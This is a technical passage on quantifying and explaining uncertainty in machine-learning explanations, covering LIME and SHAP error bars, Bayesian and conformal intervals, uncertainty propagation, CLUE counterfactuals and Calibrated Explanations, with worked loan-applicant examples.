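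Measuring contradiction over a whole dataset also takes much more computation than measuring it among each case's neighbours. The number of steps grows with $nk^2d$ for $n$ cases, $k$ neighbours per case and $d$ features. For 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, that is about 200 million steps with $k = 100$, and 20 billion if every applicant counts as a neighbour of every other.

### Doubt about which explanation is right

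Bobek and Mozolewski call contradiction between rules epistemic uncertainty, meaning doubt about which explanation is correct. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the term for doubt about which predictor is best. It fits both because more information can reduce either doubt, but the information needed is different. The bank only has to run its model on an applicant with €10,000 of debts and four years in the job to find out which rule is right about her, but it needs more data on borrowers to find out whether the model is right about her.

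The two can also vary independently. A model might refuse everyone whose debts exceed four times their income. Even if we know this formula, and so know exactly what the model will do, rules with a single threshold for debts or income can contradict each other along the diagonal boundary. Conversely, the predictions of an ensemble's members may differ widely for a type of borrower absent from their training data, while the rules fitted to their average prediction are consistent. In that case, a low CC-EDU is not a reason to trust the prediction.

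A CC-EDU of 0.025 can't be compared with an epistemic uncertainty of 0.025 bits from an ensemble, and adding the two would be meaningless. The shearer result also doesn't show that the repair worked six or seven times better there than on the benchmarks, because the neighbourhoods, thresholds and treatment of expert rules all differed. CC-EDU is best suited to comparing rule sets for the same model and data, with the same $k$, thresholds and weights.

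## Putting error bars on feature importances

Feature importances can disagree even when they explain the same applicant, as LIME's do from one run to the next. An error bar can show how much such a number varies, but its meaning depends on what the analyst allowed to vary. (The worked numbers about loans and other invented models are our own calculations.)

### How LIME and SHAP get their numbers

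LIME explains a case $x$ by fitting a weighted linear regression.

1. Generate $n$ variations $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of the case. For a table of numbers, LIME draws each feature from a bell curve. For an image, it switches patches on and off at random.
2. Run the black-box model $f$ on each variation.
3. Give each variation a weight $\pi(z_i)$, which is larger the closer it is to the case.
4. Find the coefficients that minimize

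$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi(z_i)\Big(f(z_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2.$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the importance of feature $j$.

SHAP starts from a value $v(S)$ for every set $S$ of features, which is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values and the other features take values from other people. Suppose $v(S)$ has the following values for the applicant whose probability of default is 0.70.

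| Features that keep her values | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Debts | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.35 |
| Time in the job | 0.35 |
| Debts and income | 0.65 |
| Debts and time in the job | 0.55 |
| Income and time in the job | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.70 |

If we add the features one at a time, debts contribute 0.20 when they come before income and 0.30 when they come after it. The Shapley value averages the contribution over every possible order. With $d$ features, this gives

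$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

Debts come before income in half of the orders, so they get 0.25. Income gets 0.10 and time in the job 0.05, and the three add up to 0.40, the difference between the average output and hers.

The number of possible feature sets grows from eight with three features to more than a million with 20. Decision trees have fast exact methods, but for most other models the software has to sample. If it draws feature orders at random for this applicant, the estimate for debts has a standard error of 0.016 after ten orders and 0.0016 after a thousand.

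KernelSHAP, a common version, gets the same values from a regression like LIME's. It switches features on and off and gives a set of $k$ features the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}.$$

With 20 features, a set of one feature has a weight of 0.05, and a set of ten has a weight of about one millionth. So the individual sets with the largest weights are nearly empty or nearly full.

### Three reasons why the numbers vary

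| What varies | What reduces the variation |
|---|---|
| The explainer's random samples | More samples from the same black-box model |
| The choice among nearly equal models | More training data, or knowledge that rules out some of the models |
| Noise in the input | Better measurement of the case |

Drawing more LIME samples can't make up for having too little training data. If a bank trained its model on 50 borrowers, a million LIME samples will describe that model precisely, but training on a different 50 borrowers might have produced a model that relies on income instead of debts.

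*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) similarly distinguishes the explanation of one fixed model from the average explanation over all the models a learning algorithm might produce. It adds another source of variation, the values analysts fill in for missing data. According to *φ-Table* (2025), attributions can also change with the background sample, meaning the other people whose values SHAP substitutes.

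Which source matters most depends on the problem. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) found that when the data were uncertain, the random draws of the data caused more of the error in estimated Shapley values than the limited number of random orders. In that situation, drawing more orders for each version of the data is a poor use of computing time.

### Credible intervals from BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

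Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, replaced the regression in LIME and KernelSHAP with a Bayesian one, which gives each importance a distribution. Their versions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, assume that

$$f(z) = \phi^{\top} z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ \sigma^2/\pi(z)\big),$$

so variations far from the case count as noisier. Let $Z$ hold the variations, $\Pi$ their weights and $y$ the model's outputs. With nearly uninformative priors for the noise, the best estimate of the importances is

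$$\hat\phi = (Z^{\top}\Pi Z + I)^{-1} Z^{\top}\Pi y.$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from the prior on the importances, and its effect fades as samples accumulate. The variance of a single importance is its diagonal entry in the inverse matrix multiplied by $s^2$, which estimates how far the outputs lie from the fitted formula. A 95% credible interval contains the importance with 95% probability if the regression's assumptions hold.

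The same calculation shows how many more samples an explanation needs. If each feature is on in half of the variations, the variance of an importance after $N$ samples is roughly $4s^2/(\bar\pi N)$, where $\bar\pi$ is the average weight. Suppose we have $S$ samples and want a 95% interval of $\pm W$. The standard deviation then has to be $W/1.96$, so the number of further samples is

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2} - S.$$

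For example, with $S = 100$, $s^2 = 0.04$ and $\bar\pi = 0.5$, the interval is about ±0.11. Narrowing it to ±0.04 takes about 670 more samples, and ±0.02 takes about 2,970. In this formula, $W$ is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval, although Slack and colleagues call it the width. Entering the full width therefore produces an interval twice as wide as intended.

They measured coverage, which is how often the 95% intervals contained the true importances. With the recommended priors, BayesLIME's coverage was 95.7% for images of the handwritten digit 4. BayesSHAP did less well, with coverage as low as 87.9%. A strong prior belief that the formula fits almost perfectly lowered BayesLIME's coverage to 72.2%.

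The "true" importances in this test came from running the same explainer with 10,000 samples. The coverage results from 2021 therefore show that a short run usually predicts the result of a long run, but not that the long run describes the black-box model well.

Slack and colleagues also speed up sampling by querying the model where the regression's predictions are least certain. On ImageNet photographs, this method needed about 300 queries to bring the explanation within a set distance of the 10,000-sample result, while random sampling needed more than 450. They describe the resulting explanations as highly consistent and stable. Some of that stability probably comes from better sampling, because Bayesian regression alone seems to add little.

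### Adding prior knowledge with BayLIME

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) provide evidence for this in *BayLIME*, a method with a similar name but a different purpose. They repeated explanations 200 times on house-price data and measured how well the feature rankings agreed. When the Bayesian regression had no prior knowledge, its consistency was indistinguishable from LIME's, and both methods were very inconsistent when they used fewer than about 200 samples.

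BayLIME improves consistency by combining the new samples with an earlier estimate of the importances. For a single feature, the result is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\mu_0 + \frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\hat\beta,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate, $\hat\beta$ is LIME's estimate from $n$ samples, $w$ is their weight and $\alpha$ their precision. The number $\lambda$ acts as the sample size behind the prior. Suppose earlier explanations of similar applicants put the effect of €1,000 of debt at 3 points, and LIME now gives 5 points. With $\lambda = 50$ and $\alpha w n = 150$, BayLIME returns $0.25 \times 3 + 0.75 \times 5 = 4.5$ points.

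The prior also makes the result less sensitive to the kernel width, which sets how quickly LIME's weights fall with distance. Changing the width can change an explanation even without any randomness. For the function $x^3$ at $x = 0$, where the true slope is zero, LIME gives a slope of 0.03 if the weighted samples have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a slope of 3 if the standard deviation is 1.

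Prior knowledge can also make explanations more accurate. Zhao and colleagues tested this on neural networks with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the network misclassify any image containing it. They knew where the pattern was, so they could measure its overlap with the area each method highlighted, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one type of backdoor, the overlap averaged 0.599 for LIME and 0.150 for the detection tool that supplied the prior. BayLIME combined the two and scored 0.637, so even a poor prior improved the explanations slightly.

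Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that if the prior is wrong, the explanation may be "consistently and robustly bad". If the true effect in the loan example is 5 points, the prior pulls the estimate down to 4.5. It also raises the stated precision from 150 to 200, so the interval is narrower even though the estimate is worse.

### A narrow interval around a wrong explanation

A narrow BayesLIME interval doesn't show that the explanation is right, though people can easily read it that way. Slack and colleagues prove that the width of these intervals shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows, however badly the linear formula fits the model.

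Suppose a fraud detector flags an application when exactly one of two public registers lists the applicant. One applicant appears in both, so she scores 0. If LIME generates all four combinations equally often and weights them equally, the best linear formula has a constant of 0.5 and a coefficient of zero for each register. After a million samples, the 95% interval for each importance is about ±0.002. The registers completely determine the score, but these narrow intervals would make the user very confident that they don't matter.

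The error term $\varepsilon$ reveals the problem. In this example its variance settles at 0.25, the whole variance of the detector's output, so the formula explains none of it. BayesLIME reports this uncertainty separately from the intervals, and a user should look at it first. With ordinary LIME, a user can generate new variations and compare the formula's predictions with the model's outputs.

In one test, Slack and colleagues used a function made of four linear pieces and found that importances with narrower intervals tended to be closer to the known coefficients. This result is reassuring for functions that are linear near most cases, but it doesn't help with the fraud detector.

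Other methods may disagree with LIME even when there is no sampling error. LIME measures how the score changes on average when one register changes, while SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and the average score between the two registers. For the same applicant, the score is 0 and the average is 0.5, so the exact SHAP value for each register is −0.25.

The methods can give different results even for a very simple model. Suppose a model multiplies one feature by 0.8, and the feature is 2.0 for this case and 1.5 on average. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with the input, is 0.8. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 1.6, and SHAP gives $0.8 \times (2.0 - 1.5) = 0.4$. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. An error bar for one method therefore doesn't cover its disagreement with the others, and the average of the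 three numbers would have no clear meaning.

### Models that predict equally well

Two models can also have nearly the same accuracy but rank the features differently. Suppose a borrower's debts and monthly repayments, each scaled to a variance of 1, have a correlation of 0.99. The outcome is her debts plus noise with a variance of 1. A model that uses only debts has an expected squared error of 1.00, and one that uses only repayments has 1.02. This difference is twice its standard error with about 800 test cases, or about 8,000 if the correlation is 0.999.

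This doesn't matter to someone auditing the bank's model, who has only one model to explain, but it does matter to a researcher who wants to learn what predicts default. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) addresses the second case. It proposes three methods for constructing intervals for the explanation of the best possible model, which nobody knows, instead of the one someone happened to train.

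The frequentist interval runs from the smallest to the largest importance among all models in the family whose training loss is at most $2\epsilon$ above the lowest. Here $\epsilon$ is large enough that, with 95% probability, every model's training loss is within $\epsilon$ of its expected loss. When this holds, the model with the lowest expected loss is among those considered, so the interval contains its importance. To find the ends, one trains models on a mixture of the loss and the importance, which pushes the importance as low or as high as the loss allows. This search may miss the most extreme models, so the computed interval can be too narrow.

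The Bayesian method draws models from the posterior distribution and explains each one. With 99 models, the interval from the 5th-smallest to the 95th-smallest importance of a feature has a 90% chance of containing its importance in another draw, because the interval covers 90 of the 100 gaps that the new value is equally likely to fall into.

For neural networks, nobody can sample the posterior exactly, so the third method adapts conformal prediction:

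1. Draw a model from the prior and explain it.
2. Use it to generate artificial outcomes for the real inputs.
3. Train a new model on these outcomes and explain that too.
4. Record the distance between the two explanations.
5. Repeat this 100 times. For 95% coverage, take the 96th-smallest distance and allow that much error around the explanation of the real trained model.

Its guarantee is weaker than the Bayesian one because it holds on average over models drawn from the prior rather than for the observed data.

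Marx and colleagues tested the methods on 100 artificial problems with 100 data points each. The true model was linear, and two of its three features had a correlation of 0.99. They compared their intervals with those from a naive method, which fits 100 models to parts of the data and takes the spread of their explanations. The target was 95% coverage.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
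| Naive | 50.7% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95.0% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96.0% | 1.05 |

The naive method fails because the retrained models share a bias. Marx and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so tends to split weight between correlated features. If the true weights of two correlated features are 1 and 0, a ridge penalty of 1 gives average estimates of about 0.75 and 0.25. Retraining on other parts of the data gives similar estimates every time, so they have a small spread around the wrong values.

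The Bayesian and conformal methods need a prior, and a wrong one can reduce coverage. When the true weights averaged 1 instead of the assumed 0, the Bayesian method's coverage fell to 75.1%, while the conformal method's rose to 98.7%. The conformal method's guarantee also depends on the prior, however, so other wrong priors could still make its coverage too low.

Nobody can check coverage on real data, because the best model is unknown. For networks that recognize handwritten digits, the intervals narrowed as the training set grew from 10 to 1,000 images and were negligible at 10,000. Engine displacement, horsepower and weight were clearly important in data on cars' fuel consumption, but in a dataset about proteins the intervals overlapped too much to rank the features.

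All three methods assume that the model family contains the truth. For the factory that allowed only straight lines, the best line is flat, so more data would narrow the interval for temperature's importance around zero.

### Passing noise through to the explanation

The third source of variation is noise in the input. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, compared two ways to calculate its effect on an explanation. One adds random noise to the input many times and measures the variance of the resulting explanations. The other uses a first-order formula. If $J$ contains the rate at which each importance changes with each input, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise, then

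$$\mathrm{Var}(e) \approx J\,\Sigma\,J^{\top}.$$

The same formula works for noise in the model's weights.

Take an attribution of $w \times x$, with $w = 0.8 \pm 0.1$ and $x = 2.0 \pm 0.3$, where the errors are independent standard deviations. The attribution is 1.6. It changes by 2.0 for each unit of $w$ and by 0.8 for each unit of $x$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(wx) \approx (2.0 \times 0.1)^2 + (0.8 \times 0.3)^2 = 0.0400 + 0.0576 = 0.0976,$$

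and the standard deviation is about 0.31. The exact variance is 0.0985, because the formula omits the product of the two errors, $(0.1 \times 0.3)^2$. The calculation also shows where to look for an improvement. Measuring $x$ twice as precisely would lower the standard deviation to 0.23, while halving the error in $w$ would lower it only to 0.26.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the two calculations for five attribution methods on small neural networks, one for handwritten digits and one for cars' fuel consumption. When they added noise to the weights, the calculations always agreed. But they added it only to the last layer's weights, which is an easier test than adding it to the whole network.

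Noise in the input gave mixed results. The calculations agreed on both datasets for occlusion, which covers parts of the input and measures how the output changes. On the car data, they also agreed for gradient times input and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path to the input.

On the car data, explanations from two purely gradient-based methods, saliency and guided backpropagation, did not vary when the noise was small. On the digits, the variance of explanations from all four gradient-based methods instead stopped falling below a certain noise level. Chiaburu and colleagues trace both results to ReLU, a function in many networks that returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged.

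A single ReLU shows how an explanation can have zero variance at one input and a variance that doesn't shrink with the noise at another. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. At an input of 2, small noise never changes the slope, so an explanation based on the slope has zero variance. At an input of 0, noise of any size makes the slope 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so the variance is 0.25 however small the noise is. The first-order formula can't describe this jump in the slope.

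The zero variance is correct because the slope doesn't change. But a user who sees a stable slope might wrongly conclude that noise in the input doesn't affect the prediction.

Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that adding noise to a model's weights approximates epistemic uncertainty. This seems true only if the size of the noise matches how uncertain the weights remain given the training data. They chose a range of noise levels themselves, so their results measure how sensitive an explanation is to that noise rather than its uncertainty.

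### Recent intervals for Shapley values

In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ask how much SHAP values could change if the training data contained a few more cases with unknown outcomes. They keep the tree's structure fixed and use the imprecise Dirichlet model to vary each leaf's probability, from its value if all the extra cases in the leaf are negative to its value if all are positive.

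One extra case can move the probability in a leaf with 20 positives out of 60 from 0.333 to between 0.328 and 0.344, and in a leaf with 2 out of 6 to between 0.286 and 0.429. For a fixed tree, SHAP values are weighted sums of the leaf probabilities, so their lowest and highest possible values are quick to compute. The user chooses only the total number of extra cases, and the method places them where they change the SHAP values most.

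In an example with two extra cases, a tree predicted that a patient didn't have diabetes. Her glucose level contributed 0.137 to this prediction, with an interval of 0.133 to 0.141, and her body-mass index contributed 0.130, with an interval of 0.122 to 0.135. These intervals overlap, so it isn't clear which feature contributed more. But both are well above the interval for her age, 0.053 to 0.073, so glucose and body-mass index remain the top two. If the extra cases are instead spread at random and the ends of the interval are averaged, the intervals for glucose and body-mass index no longer overlap.

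Two importances can have overlapping intervals even when their order is certain. If one importance is 1.1 times a leaf's probability, the other equals that probability, and the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then the intervals are 0.44 to 0.66 and 0.40 to 0.60. They overlap, but the first importance is always larger. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend calculating an interval for the difference between two importances.

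They also checked whether the features with wide intervals were those whose SHAP values varied most when the model was retrained on resampled data. The rank correlation between interval width and this variation was 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests. This supports using the intervals to find the least stable importances, at least in forests. But rank correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the intervals could still be much narrower than the variation from retraining, which can also change the structure of the trees.

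In the random forests, the intervals tended to be wider where the predicted probability was near one half. *RoSHAP* (2026) describes an earlier finding that uncertain predictions can lead to unstable attributions, especially for inputs unlike the training data. But the model that outputs 0.50 for everybody shows that the uncertainty of a prediction isn't a substitute for the uncertainty of its explanation.

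Conformal methods need examples where the right answer is known, so they suit fast approximations of Shapley values, where one can compute the slow version for some cases and measure the error. Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2024) use conformal prediction to estimate the quality of such approximations in *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction*, though even a good approximation describes only the one model.

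*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) is closer to a check on fidelity. It selects enough important features to preserve the model's prediction when the others are removed, and users can set how reliably the prediction must be preserved. Higher reliability leads to a larger set of features.

Other recent papers give intervals for quantities other than one feature's importance to one prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives intervals for whole types of data, such as images or text. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) gives confidence intervals for the average size of a feature's SHAP values across a population. We can learn little about any one applicant from a narrow interval for that average. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) instead attributes the width of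 a prediction interval to the features.

### Measuring the three spreads

An analyst can measure each source of variation by changing one thing at a time.

1. Keep the model and the case fixed, and run the explainer 50 times with new random seeds. If the spread is too large, use more samples. Four times as many should halve it.
2. Fix the seed and the background sample, and retrain the model 50 times on resampled data with new starting weights. Discard models that are clearly less accurate on held-out data, and include other model families if they predict about as well.
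3. Return to the original model and the fixed seed, and vary the input by its actual measurement error. If applicants' stated debts are typically wrong by €500, use €500.

The fixed seed matters in the second and third steps. Chiaburu and colleagues note that for LIME and KernelSHAP, the spread never falls below the explainer's own sampling noise, however small the change in the input. An analyst who can't fix the seed can subtract the sampling variance from the total variance. With a total standard deviation of 0.05 and a sampling error of 0.03, the remaining standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.05^2 - 0.03^2} = 0.04$.

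For the applicant whose loan the bank refused, the results might look like this.

| What changes | Debts (0.25) | Income (0.10) | Runs in which debts rank above income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | ±0.01 | ±0.01 | 50 of 50 |
| Trained model | ±0.09 | ±0.08 | 41 of 50 |
| Measured input | ±0.03 | ±0.01 | 50 of 50 |

If the three are independent, they combine to about ±0.095 for debts. The combined figure doesn't show that almost all of the variation comes from the choice of model, and that more samples from the explainer would therefore barely reduce it.

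LIME's importances should come with a measure of how well its linear formula predicts the model's outputs on new variations of the input. SHAP guarantees that its values add up to the right total, so checking the total isn't enough to show that the individual values are reliable.

Which spread to show depends on the question. The applicant wants to know why this model refused her, so she needs the spread caused by errors in her recorded debts, not the variation between retrained models. A researcher who wants to know whether debts predict default better than income needs the second row. Even if that spread is narrow, it doesn't show that paying off debts prevents default, since Marx and colleagues warn that explanations of the true data-generating process don't generally show causes.

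## Explaining why the model is unsure and choosing an explanation to match

An error bar on a feature importance shows how far to trust the explanation, but it doesn't show why the model was unsure about the applicant in the first place. Several methods explain the model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. A 2025 proposal goes further and uses the kind of uncertainty to decide which explanation a user should see. (The worked numbers about loans and machines, and the averages of published results, are our own calculations.)

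### Shapley values for entropy

A feature can contribute nothing to a prediction and still determine how uncertain that prediction is. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an outcome whose mean is one feature, $X$, and whose standard deviation is another, $Z$. The best prediction is $X$, so SHAP gives $Z$ zero importance, although $Z$ alone determines how far the outcome is likely to be from the prediction.

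Their solution keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value of a set of features $S$. It is now the entropy of the outcome when we know only those features:

$$v_H(S) = H(Y \mid x_S).$$

Suppose the entropy for a new applicant is 1.0 bit if the bank knows neither her income nor her debts, 0.9 if it knows only her income, 0.6 if it knows only her debts, and 0.3 if it knows both. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

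$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12(0.9 - 1.0) + \tfrac12(0.3 - 0.6) = -0.2,$$

$$\phi_{\text{debts}} = \tfrac12(0.6 - 1.0) + \tfrac12(0.3 - 0.9) = -0.5.$$

The contributions add up to −0.7 bits, which is the total drop in uncertainty from 1.0 to 0.3 bits. A contribution can also be positive. For instance, learning that someone started her job last month might make the bank less sure about her.

Calculating $v_H$ exactly requires a prediction for every set of features. In their experiments, Watson and colleagues use a variant that needs only the trained model and averages its entropy over cases that share the features in $S$. The two versions can give contributions with opposite signs. At the second factory, a high-vibration machine has an entropy of 0.286 bits. Without the vibration reading it would be 0.971, so $v_H$ gives vibration a contribution of −0.685. But the average entropy over all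 machines is 0.241 when both sensors are available, so the variant gives +0.045. The positive number means this machine is slightly harder to predict than average, but an engineer could easily misread it as evidence that the sensor made the prediction less certain.

The same calculation can explain the aleatoric or the epistemic part of an ensemble's entropy. Watson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that other researchers dispute dividing entropy into a sum of these two parts. If the two estimates rank cases in nearly the same order, as they did on ImageNet, explaining them separately is unlikely to add much.

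The method worked well in tests where the researchers knew the source of the uncertainty. In artificial data with ten features, five determined the mean and the other five determined the variance. The features that affected only the mean had contributions to the variance clustered around zero. With half of the data entries deleted, the method still ranked a relevant feature above an irrelevant one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, the researchers added a little noise to one feature in each of four standard datasets, and that feature received large positive or negative contributions. A bank could use the method to find out why its model has suddenly become less sure, for example after a change in how applicants report their income.

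### Explaining each member of an ensemble

Another approach compares the explanations of an ensemble's members. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes a method that computes feature attributions for each member and then the covariance matrix of those attributions.

Suppose an ensemble has two members that both predict a 70% chance of default for an applicant, against an average of 30% across applicants. One member attributes the extra 0.40 to debts and the other attributes it to income. Across the two members, each feature's attribution has a variance of 0.04, and their covariance is −0.04. The four entries of the covariance matrix add up to 0.04 + 0.04 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 0, which is the variance of the two predictions. The members make the same prediction for different reasons, which the average attributions of 0.20 each would not show. If the second member instead attributed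 0.10 to debts and nothing to income, it would predict 40%. The predictions would then have a variance of 0.0225, all from debts.

Other methods target one kind of uncertainty. To explain aleatoric uncertainty, one can add a variance output to a trained network and apply an ordinary attribution method to it. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) instead reconstructs each patient's record and scores each feature by its reconstruction error. A second version multiplies the error by the feature's importance for the prediction, so an unusual value counts less if the model hardly uses that feature. Reconstruction errors suit epistemic uncertainty better than aleatoric uncertainty, because they show which values are unusual. For example, a patient with a common set of symptoms and a 50% chance of recovery might have almost no reconstruction error.

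### Searching for an input the model would be sure about

When a model is unsure about an input, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE) shows the user a similar one that the model would be sure about. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues designed it for Bayesian neural networks (*Getting a CLUE*, 2020), but it also works with ordinary ones.

Changing an image's pixels directly to reduce the uncertainty tends to produce meaningless noise about which the network happens to be confident. CLUE avoids this with a generative model, which compresses each input into a short list of numbers $z$ and can turn such a list back into a realistic input $\mu(z)$. CLUE starts from the numbers for the original input $x_0$ and adjusts them to minimize

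$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{H}\big(y \mid \mu(z)\big) + d\big(\mu(z), x_0\big).$$

The first term is the black-box model's uncertainty about the new input, and the second is a weighted distance from the original. Suppose one candidate has an uncertainty of 0.2 and a distance of 0.5, and another has an uncertainty of 0.5 and a distance of 0.1. Their totals are 0.7 and 0.6, so CLUE selects the closer one. If we halve the weight on distance, the totals become 0.45 and 0.55, and it selects the less uncertain one.

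In a user study, Antorán and colleagues showed machine-learning graduate students one person the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about. The students then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third person. Four groups of ten students answered 18 questions each, and the groups differed only in where the "certain" example came from.

| Source of the "certain" example | All questions | Model was certain (10 questions) | Model was uncertain (8 questions) |
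|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Random | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| One step along the gradient | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

(We inferred the numbers of questions in the last two columns from the percentages.) CLUE's advantage comes almost entirely from cases where the model was certain. The other groups mostly answered "uncertain" whether or not the model was, and giving that answer every time would score 44%. The results are good evidence that CLUE helps technically trained people predict when a model will be unsure. The study didn't test whether CLUE helps them make better decisions, and with only 18 questions, a different selection of cases might have changed the size of the gap.

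A serious objection is that many different answers may fit the same input. Antorán and colleagues give an example from a dataset about reoffending, a woman over 45 who was charged with a felony and had one earlier conviction. Changing the charge to a misdemeanour and removing the conviction made the model confident. Changing her sex to male and her age to between 25 and 45 also worked, as did making all four changes. A fourth attempt, which changed her age and race, failed. Someone who saw only the first answer might think that her criminal record caused the uncertainty.

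Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *δ-CLUE*, respond by returning a set of answers. Their method starts the search from many points and keeps it within a distance $\delta$ of the original in the generative model's space. They tested it on the eight most uncertain images in a test set of handwritten digits. One unclear 7, for example, could become either a clear 7 or a clear 9, which is more informative than either answer alone. A small $\delta$ typically gave only one digit, while a larger one gave more digits and lower uncertainty but changed the image more.

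The explanations in such a set can also be nearly the same. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) therefore adds a version that looks for distinct explanations. It also adds a version that learns one transformation for a whole group of uncertain inputs, instead of searching separately for each one.

CLUE also depends on the quality of its generative model. If that model is too simple, compressing and rebuilding an input removes unusual details, which by itself lowers the black-box model's uncertainty. The explanation then highlights the details the generative model couldn't reproduce. To check for this, one can run the black-box model on the rebuilt input before the search. If the uncertainty has already fallen a lot, the generative model needs more capacity.

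Users should not treat CLUE's answer as advice. Suppose the bank's model is unsure about an applicant because it has seen few people with new jobs, and CLUE shows a similar applicant with five years in the job. The applicant could wait four years, but the bank could also reduce the uncertainty by collecting records of people who have just started work. If the uncertainty is aleatoric, the example only shows a type of person whose outcome is easier to predict. Users therefore need to know which kind of uncertainty CLUE was minimizing.

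### Calibrated Explanations

Calibrated Explanations, which Helena Löfström and co-workers published in 2024, attaches an interval for the probability to a prediction and shows how the interval would move under different conditions. The interval comes from a calibration method that *Venn-Abers predictors* (2012) introduced. For a loan applicant, it works as follows:

1. Hold back some past borrowers from training, and run the model to get a score for each.
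2. Add the applicant to this group as if she had repaid, and fit a step function that never falls as the score rises. Its value at her score is $p_0$.
3. Repeat this as if she had defaulted, which gives $p_1$.

Suppose her score falls on a step with $n$ held-back borrowers, $k$ of whom defaulted, and adding her doesn't change which borrowers share the step. The interval is then

$$[p_0, p_1] = \left[\frac{k}{n+1},\ \frac{k+1}{n+1}\right].$$

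If six of nine borrowers defaulted, the imprecise Dirichlet model with $s = 1$ gives the interval [0.60, 0.70] for the probability of default. If 66 of 99 did, it gives [0.66, 0.67]. A common way to reduce an interval $[p_0, p_1]$ to a single probability is $p_1/(1 - p_0 + p_1)$, which is 0.64 for the wider interval.

*Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022) explains that the method's guarantee requires only exchangeability. But the guarantee applies to whichever of the two probabilities matches the applicant's true outcome, and nobody knows that outcome when the bank decides.

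Calibrated Explanations changes one feature at a time and computes a new interval. For the applicant whom the bank refused, the rules might look like this:

| Condition | Interval for default |
|---|---|
| Her present situation | [0.66, 0.74] |
| Debts below €5,000 | [0.40, 0.46] |
| More than three years in the job | [0.44, 0.72] |

With lower debts, the whole interval would fall below the bank's limit of 0.50. With more time in the job, the interval would span the limit, so this change might not be enough. A table of single probabilities wouldn't show this difference in reliability.

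The width of the interval partly reflects epistemic uncertainty, because holding back more borrowers usually makes the interval narrower. But the interval depends on the applicant only through her score, so, as with decalibration, it can be very narrow for an applicant unlike anyone in the training data. The width also leaves out the possibility that other training data would have given her a different score, because the method does not retrain the model.

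Like other intervals from the imprecise Dirichlet model, this one can understate the uncertainty about the default rate itself, because its width only measures how much one more outcome could change the calibrated probability. To detect unfamiliar applicants, a bank still needs an ensemble or a measure of distance from the training data.

The width is more informative for a decision tree. *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers* (2023) puts an interval at the end of each rule in a tree. All the cases that meet a rule's conditions have the same score, so the width reflects how many held-back cases support the rule, unless the step function merges that rule with another. Such an interval would have helped with the uID3 rule that had a certainty of 0.88 but rested on a single machine. If the only held-back machine that met its conditions was safe, the interval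 for the risk of a crash would be [0, 0.5].

There is little evidence about which of these approaches works best. In *Concerning Uncertainty*, Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers on explanations that include uncertainty and found that researchers evaluated their methods inconsistently and paid limited attention to users. They recommend calibration and counterfactuals as promising directions, but two of the four authors helped to develop Calibrated Explanations.

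### Choosing an explanation by the kind of uncertainty

Antorán and colleagues suggested explaining a prediction with feature importances when the model is confident and using CLUE when it isn't. They argued that the explanation of an uncertain prediction depends too much on chance details of training, such as the network's random starting weights.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose a rule that uses both kinds of uncertainty:

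1. If epistemic uncertainty is high, withhold the explanation and tell the user that the model lacks training.
2. If epistemic uncertainty is low and aleatoric uncertainty is high, give a counterfactual.
3. If both are low, give feature importances.

An explanation describes the model, and the model is unreliable where it had little data. Where there is plenty of data but the classes are mixed, a case with the other outcome should be close by, so a counterfactual needs only a small change. Feature importances may be unstable there, because a small change in the input can alter the prediction. Where the classes are well separated, importances should be stable, and a counterfactual would need a large change.

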